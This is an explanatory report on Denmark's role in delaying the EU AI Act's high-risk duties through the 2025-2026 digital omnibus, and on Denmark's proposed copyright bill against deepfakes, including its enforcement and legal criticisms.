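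Before the presidency, the Danish Ministry of Digital Affairs had proposed a postponement unless the standards were ready in time. It did so in *Comments on the upcoming Apply AI Strategy*, a response to Commission plans for promoting the use of AI. Poland, then in the chair, promoted the idea at a ministers' meeting on 6 June 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation*. Heise's *AI Regulation* adds that the Czech Republic proposed two more years and that Germany was open to an extension. Stage Olsen went further and asked for a moratorium on all new digital rules. Sweden's prime minister also called for a pause, but Spain's digital minister preferred "synchronizing our clocks" to stopping them, according to the think tank CEPA.

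In July the chief executives of more than 40 European companies, including ASML, Siemens and Mistral, asked for a two-year delay to the AI Act. Stage Olsen said in an interview that there were "no sacred cows" in EU digital law (Kroet, 2025, *EU should simplify its AI Act and digital rulebook, says Danish minister*). She denied that American pressure had anything to do with the push to simplify the rules.

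The Commission was still resisting a pause on 22 September, when one of its officials told members of the European Parliament that a general moratorium was not on the table, Euronews (2025) reported. In a discussion note dated 23 September, Denmark asked the member states whether the late standards could justify a pause. They were divided, according to Agence Europe's *EU27 remain divided over potential postponement of implementation of AI Act*.

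In Horsens, Stage Olsen continued to push for a regulatory pause. Stieffatre's *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause* quotes her as asking what the point of the rules was if companies could not comply, and saying that the EU had itself to blame. The Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Portugal also supported a pause.

On 14 October the Danish Government (2025) formally asked the Commission to extend the high-risk deadlines by at least a year, arguing that this would make compliance realistic while keeping some pressure on the standards bodies. Its other requests would have changed the Act more. Denmark wanted to let small companies produce technical documentation only on demand, and to free companies from assessing how their high-risk systems affect fundamental rights. It also asked the Commission to replace the duty to train staff in AI with non-binding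 guidance.

### The omnibus and the handover to Cyprus

The European Commission presented the digital omnibus on 19 November 2025, with separate proposals on AI and on other digital law. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) would tie the start of the high-risk duties to the arrival of standards or other support. Companies would have six months for stand-alone systems and twelve for AI built into products once the Commission confirmed that enough support was available. If the Commission never confirmed this, the duties would begin anyway on a final date.

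Denmark got part of what it had asked for. The Commission proposed to shift the duty on AI training from companies to itself and the member states, and to give slightly larger firms some of the relief available to small ones. The measures it listed do not include dropping companies' fundamental rights assessments.

Only six weeks of the presidency remained. Officials first discussed the omnibus package on 1 December, and 14 member states then sent written comments. Telecoms ministers debated it on 5 December and welcomed it, but insisted that simplification should not become deregulation.

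Denmark then separated the question of dates from the rest. In *Omnibus VII (part on AI)* (2025), a note for a meeting on 15 December, the Danish Presidency of the Council of the EU asked whether governments wanted a delay at all, how long it should be, and whether it should depend on the standards. Before listing these questions, the presidency said it intended to move quickly on the extension, an example of how a chair can use an agenda to steer a discussion. Denmark had neither an agreed Council position nor a draft compromise to hand over to Cyprus. The discussion was meant to give Cyprus a better idea of where governments stood before it drafted a compromise.

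Cyprus had its own note ready on 18 December and drafted the first compromise in January (Agence Europe, *EU Council puts brakes on Commission's ambitions to simplify AI Act*). The Council and Parliament both rejected the moving start date in favour of fixed dates (Lewis Silkin, *The latest on the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). They reached a deal in early May 2026. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (ComplexDiscovery), and the Council approved it on 29 June.

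| Duties | Original start | Commission proposal, November 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring | 2 August 2026 | Six months after support is confirmed, 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into products | 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after support is confirmed, 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |

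The final law also contains changes that had little to do with Denmark's campaign. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* lists a new ban, from December 2026, on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Member states have until 2 August 2027 to set up a regulatory sandbox, a year longer than before. Companies must still support their staff's understanding of AI, a duty that is weaker than the original but stronger than the guidance Denmark had wanted.

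During the 2026 talks, Denmark defended the Act. Some negotiators wanted to move whole product laws out of the full high-risk regime and leave AI in those products to each sector's rules. Denmark, Slovenia and Spain's *Simplification Without Deregulation* objected that this would remove duties such as incident reporting, and that new standards for each sector would bring back the delays the omnibus was meant to fix. The three countries lost on machinery. Under Articles 2 and 3 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

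### Was the delay justified?

The missing standards are a strong argument. Without them, a small firm that sells hiring software would have to decide for itself what "suitable" data means, pay for documentation on that basis, and perhaps redo it a year later when the standard came out. Large companies can afford the lawyers for this. In its recitals, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) attributes the heavier-than-expected burden of compliance to late standards and slow preparations in the member states.

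There is less evidence on cost. The Commission estimated that its AI proposal as a whole could save businesses, authorities and the public between EUR 297 million and 433 million, but it did not carry out a formal impact assessment because it considered the changes technical. The Danish government cited a study that put the cost of complying with the GDPR at close to EUR 2 billion a year for Danish companies alone. If both figures are roughly right, the AI Act was a small part of the burden Denmark was complaining about.

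But the delay means that a job applicant wrongly rejected by a hiring system has to wait 16 months longer for the Act's protections. Some of the loss is permanent, because the Act mostly exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers later change the design significantly. A later start therefore exempts more systems.

Delay also penalised firms that had paid to comply on time while their competitors waited. Mondaq's *Europe's digital rulebook is being rewritten* pointed out that the Commission's moving date made planning harder for all companies, because they could not tell whether their duties would begin in 2026, 2027 or 2028. Fixed dates resolved this only in the summer of 2026. The Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, warned of a vicious circle in which talk of a pause gives governments a reason to put off naming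 their supervisors. Denmark had at least drafted its law on high-risk systems by then.

### Denmark's share

Some delay would probably have happened without Denmark. The standards would have been late under any presidency, Poland had raised the idea of a delay before Denmark took over, and large states and companies supported it. The Commission changed its position between September and November, while Denmark was pressing it, but Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose report on competitiveness had shaped the simplification agenda, also called for a pause in September. The Commission's proposal does not seem to owe much to Denmark, which had asked for a delay of at least a year. The Commission offered up to 16 months, through a mechanism Denmark had not requested.

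Denmark can more plausibly claim to have saved time. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original duties would have begun, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). If the Council had waited for the Cypriot presidency before discussing the dates, it might have missed that deadline, although Cyprus and the Parliament would presumably have worked faster.

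## The bill against deepfakes

Denmark's bill against deepfakes comes from the Ministry of Culture (Kulturministeriet), although many accounts credit the Ministry of Digital Affairs. It would amend the Copyright Act to ban publishing realistic digital imitations of a person's appearance, voice or movements without that person's consent. The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced the bill in the Folketing on 8 October 2026 and hoped it would take effect at the turn of the year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). It does not appear to have passed by early December.

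Many websites nevertheless say that Denmark passed the law in 2025 or early 2026. They may have mistaken the start date in an early draft for the date of a finished law.

### Why the first attempt failed

Jakob Engel-Schmidt, then culture minister, announced the plan on 24 April 2025, according to Mondaq's *The Danish Copyright Act*. On 26 June nine parties agreed to it, from the Red-Green Alliance on the left to the Denmark Democrats on the right. The Ministry of Culture then took comments on a first draft from 7 July to 21 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Culture closes consultation on bill amending Copyright Act*. That draft, *Forslag til Lov om ændring af lov om ophavsret*, gave 31 March 2026 as the start date.

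EU member states must notify the European Commission of planned rules for online services and must normally wait three months before adopting them. The Commission sent its comments on the Danish draft on 3 February 2026, according to IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026). Such comments do not block a law, but the country must take them into account as far as possible. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) noted in January that the law's planned start had been delayed to July.

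Before the March election, the legal expert Terese Foged said the bill was part of the government's programme for the parliamentary year but had not yet reached the Folketing. It is unclear whether ministers ever introduced it. If they did, it lapsed at the election like other unfinished bills. The bill most likely failed for lack of time, since all four parties in the new coalition had signed the 2025 agreement and Stampe took up the plan again in the autumn.

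*Draft act amending the Copyright Act*, the revised version with the July start date, explains the proposed rules at length. Judging by B.T.'s report and Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026), Stampe's bill keeps the draft's main features, but individual clauses may have changed.

### What counts as realistic

The general protection, in section 73a of the revised draft, covers everyone, including foreigners and people who are not famous. It would forbid sharing realistic, digitally generated imitations of a person's physical characteristics with the public without that person's consent. An imitation of a distinctive voice alone can fall under the ban. Making a deepfake and keeping it private would remain legal under these rules.

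An imitation is "realistic" if people could confuse it with a genuine picture or recording. In the Ministry of Culture's examples, discreet fangs or elven ears might not be enough to take an imitation outside the ban, but neon green skin and pink eyes probably would be. A digital painting of someone is allowed because nobody would mistake it for reality.

According to the draft's notes, a clear statement that a video is a digital imitation will normally remove the risk of confusion, and with it the protection. But the AI Act requires many deepfakes to carry such a label. According to Communia (2026), an association that campaigns for the public domain, the Commission pointed out that obeying the labelling rule could therefore leave the victim unprotected. Someone could publish a convincing video of a neighbour, label it as AI-generated and argue that the ban did not apply. This is a serious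 gap, because a humiliating video can hurt even when everyone knows it is fake. It is not clear whether the October bill closes it.

The protection lasts until 50 years after the year of the person's death. The Ministry of Culture justifies this by saying that fakes of dead people can distress their relatives and spread misinformation. News media may show an imitation without consent in some reports on current events.

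### Extra protection for performers

Section 65a would give performers a separate right against realistic digital imitations of their performances. This is a neighbouring right, which is related to copyright but protects something other than an author's work. Danish law already stops people from copying a singer's recordings, but not from making new ones that sound the same.

The Ministry of Culture was mainly concerned with music. Streaming services and social media increasingly carry songs with exact digital copies of a singer's voice, and these compete with the singer's own releases. People may still imitate singers themselves, as a tribute band does when it plays live, and the draft does not aim to restrict legitimate cover versions. The right lasts for the same 50 years after death, but it covers only nationals and residents of the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and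 Liechtenstein).

The bill also extends performers' rights to acrobats, magicians and others whose acts do not interpret a literary or artistic work. Danish lawmakers left them out in 1961 because they found the group too hard to define. The Ministry of Culture argues that AI has made the distinction more important. It is unclear whether a song written by a computer counts as a "work", so a singer who performs one may currently have no rights in the performance. Athletes remain unprotected if their performance expresses only technical skill, endurance or tactics.

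### Satire

The general ban does not apply to imitations that are mainly caricature, satire, parody, pastiche or criticism of power or society. This exception does not cover misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests, such as their health, privacy, reputation or property.

Justitia, a Danish legal think tank, objected that Danish law does not clearly define "misinformation", so satirists cannot know when they lose their protection. A member of parliament raised this with the minister in a written question in Folketinget's *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del*, and asked whether the government had documented any deepfake that threatened Danish democracy. The misinformation clause stayed in the revised draft, and Euronews described the same limit in the October bill.

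The draft mainly leaves it to courts to weigh freedom of expression against the harm in each case. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, politicians must tolerate more criticism than private people. According to the draft's notes, obvious or clearly marked satire is safe. This protects a crude joke about a prime minister better than satire that works by looking real at first, as many good hoaxes do.

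Stampe accepts that the line will be difficult to draw and wants the courts to draw it. Someone turned one of her own profile pictures into a video in which she appeared to speak, and she told reporters that she found this very intrusive even if it ended with the word "satire" or came from a satirical page. But under the revised draft, a clear label like that would probably make the video legal. The bill applies more clearly to her other example, hundreds of false posts about Greenland that misused the politician Karsten Hønge.

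Courts will also hear few of these disputes, because platforms decide first. A platform risks liability if it leaves up an illegal video but loses very little if it removes a lawful joke. The person who posted the joke can complain, but political jokes date quickly, and it may no longer be topical by the time the complaint is resolved.

### One fake video, step by step

Suppose a stranger publishes a fake video in which a schoolteacher insults her pupils. The bill would help her most when she reports it.

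The Digital Services Act requires platforms to accept users' notices of illegal content. Content can be illegal under national as well as EU law, so a Danish rule can affect an American company. The European Parliamentary Research Service points out that the notice must explain precisely why the content is illegal. Under the bill, the teacher could write that the video imitates her, looks real and appeared without her consent. She would not have to show that the stranger meant harm.

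The platform must then decide and tell her the result. If her notice makes the breach obvious and the platform does nothing, it can lose its usual protection from liability for what users post. She can challenge a refusal through the platform's complaints system or go to court. Under the revised draft, a court can order the video removed from the service where it appeared.

Removal may only mean blocking the video for viewers in Denmark. In its paper on the June 2025 agreement, Kulturministeriet acknowledged that people in other countries might still be able to see it. Blocking may be enough for a teacher whose pupils and neighbours live in Denmark, although anyone can get round it with a service that hides their location. It helps someone with family or an employer abroad much less. Some platforms will delete the video everywhere because it also breaks their own terms, but the Danish rule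 does not require this. The rule also does not stop other users from posting copies, which the person shown may have to report one by one.

Compensation is harder to get. According to the law firm Lindahl's article *Denmark takes a stand against deepfakes*, the teacher would have to sue the stranger herself, and what she could recover would depend on ordinary Danish rules on damages. Performers are better off, because the Copyright Act's compensation rules would apply to imitations of their performances.

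A person depicted in a deepfake has to identify its publisher before she can sue. Breaking the new rule would not be a crime, so she could not rely on the police to do this unless the video also broke the criminal code. If the publisher lives abroad, she also needs a court that can hear the case and another country's help in enforcing the judgment. The draft bill leaves this to the general rules on jurisdiction and choice of law. In practice, a Danish claim for damages poses little risk to an anonymous publisher outside the EU.

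The revised draft contains no fines for breaking the new protections, so press reports of heavy fines for platforms are misleading. The Ministry of Culture had already ruled out fines and imprisonment for violators in 2025, as reported in The Star's *Denmark seeks to make it illegal to spread deepfake images* (2025). With or without the bill, the Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6 per cent of a platform's worldwide annual turnover for failing to meet the Act's own duties, such as handling notices properly. A single wrong decision about a video would be unlikely to lead to such a fine.

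### What existing law already covers

Danish and EU law already apply to many deepfakes, as the notes to the revised draft describe in detail. The main rules compare as follows.

| Law | What it covers | Limits for the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal Code, section 264e | Improper impersonation, or sharing material that improperly manipulates someone's appearance; also making such material if it is sexual | Requires intent; the victim usually has to bring the case |
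| Criminal Code, section 267 | Statements or acts that damage a person's honour | The victim usually has to bring the case |
| GDPR | Use of images or voices that identify a person | Gives way where it would conflict with freedom of expression |
| Marketing Practices Act | Commercial use of a person's picture without consent | Does not reach private or political videos |
| AI Act, Article 50(4) | Deepfakes by professional users | Requires a label, not consent |
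| Deepfake bill, section 73a | Publishing a realistic imitation without consent | No criminal penalty; a label may defeat the claim |

The courts have added some protection beyond what is in statute. The draft's notes cite a 1965 Supreme Court judgment involving the actor Buster Larsen for the principle that commercial use of someone's picture requires consent. They cite another, from 2010, for the right to compensation when publication of a picture unlawfully violates a person. The bill would supplement these principles.

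The bill's main advantage is that a victim has less to prove. A fake video in which a man recommends a political party he dislikes is not sexual, commercial or obviously defamatory, and a platform might hesitate to call it improper under the criminal code. Under section 73a, his lack of consent would normally be enough. The bill also covers careless sharing, unlike a criminal rule that requires intent.

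The bill adds less protection against sexual deepfakes than the publicity suggests. *Denmark eyes new law to stop AI deepfakes* (Arab Times, 2025), an Associated Press story, describes how in 2021 the Danish streamer Marie Watson received a fake nude picture of herself, made from one of her holiday photos, from an unknown Instagram account. The criminal code now covers both making and sharing such pictures. The proposed section 73a would apply only if the sender also published the picture, because sending it to Watson alone would not make it available to the public.

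### Should a face belong in the Copyright Act?

Bernt Hugenholtz, a Dutch copyright professor, argued in August 2025 that Denmark had the right idea but the wrong legal framework. Folketinget's *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del* (2025) includes a request for the minister to respond to this criticism and explain an apparent paradox: copyright traditionally helps people share and exploit creative work through licences and payment, whereas the bill is supposed to stop people from sharing imitations.

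The objection matters in practice because the revised draft lets people transfer, by agreement, their consent and the right to later use of an imitation. A young actor might sign a standard contract that gives a company broad rights to her digital double, and years later see it advertise something she finds offensive. The GDPR, however, lets people withdraw consent to the use of their data at any time. Because the bill is meant to supplement the GDPR, a company could hold a valid contract and still lose its legal basis for using the actor's data, and courts would have to resolve the conflict.

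The Ministry of Culture replies in the draft's notes that the general protection is closely related to the performers' right, and that the Copyright Act already governs much of the material from which people make deepfakes. This explains why the Act is a convenient place for the protection, but does not show that putting it there is safe. A better defence is that the draft rules out collective licences for personal characteristics, so an organisation could not license the faces of people who had never agreed. People can also already sell the use of their image, and a clearer right might give them more power against a company that now uses it without permission.

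In another small concession, the revised draft would add "etc." after "copyright" in the title of the Copyright Act, a change absent from the July 2025 draft. This would make the title more accurate but would not address the contracts.

In the Netherlands, member of parliament Rosemarijn Dral has also put forward a proposal on deepfakes. *The Dutch and Danish proposals for legislation on deepfakes* (Visser, 2026) compares it with the Danish one. Hugenholtz's criticism was aimed at both proposals.

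Placing performers' protection in copyright law also creates a problem for platforms. EU copyright law makes large sharing services responsible for certain material that users upload, and in practice they use filters to find it. According to Communia, the Commission feared that the Danish draft would oblige these services to filter for realistic imitations of performances as well. That would be difficult to do accurately, because filters can compare an upload with a known recording, but a deepfake song is a new recording. The software would have to determine whether a voice sounded too much like a particular singer's, and could easily block lawful cover versions.

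### The push for EU-wide rules

Engel-Schmidt hoped to win other governments' support for the idea during Denmark's EU presidency. In November 2025 he said that several countries, including France and Ireland, had shown interest in the Danish bill, though such interest is still some way short of a proposal from the Commission. A common European rule would make the teacher's notice valid in all 27 member states and remove much of the uncertainty about which country's law applies, but it would not cover viewers in the rest of the world.

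The EU's new rules have concentrated on sexual deepfakes. The European Parliament backed the AI Act's new ban on AI for making them, according to Kammer's *EU-Parlament beschließt Verbot von KI für sexualisierte Deepfakes* (2026). The ban targets the AI systems, whereas the Danish bill targets publication. The ban would not help the teacher or a singer whose voice someone has copied.

A 2024 EU directive on violence against women goes further on publication, requiring member states to criminalise sharing sexual deepfakes without consent where this is likely to cause serious harm. Denmark has campaigned for stronger rules, but the directive does not bind it, because the directive rests on the EU's powers over criminal justice and Denmark has an opt-out from these.
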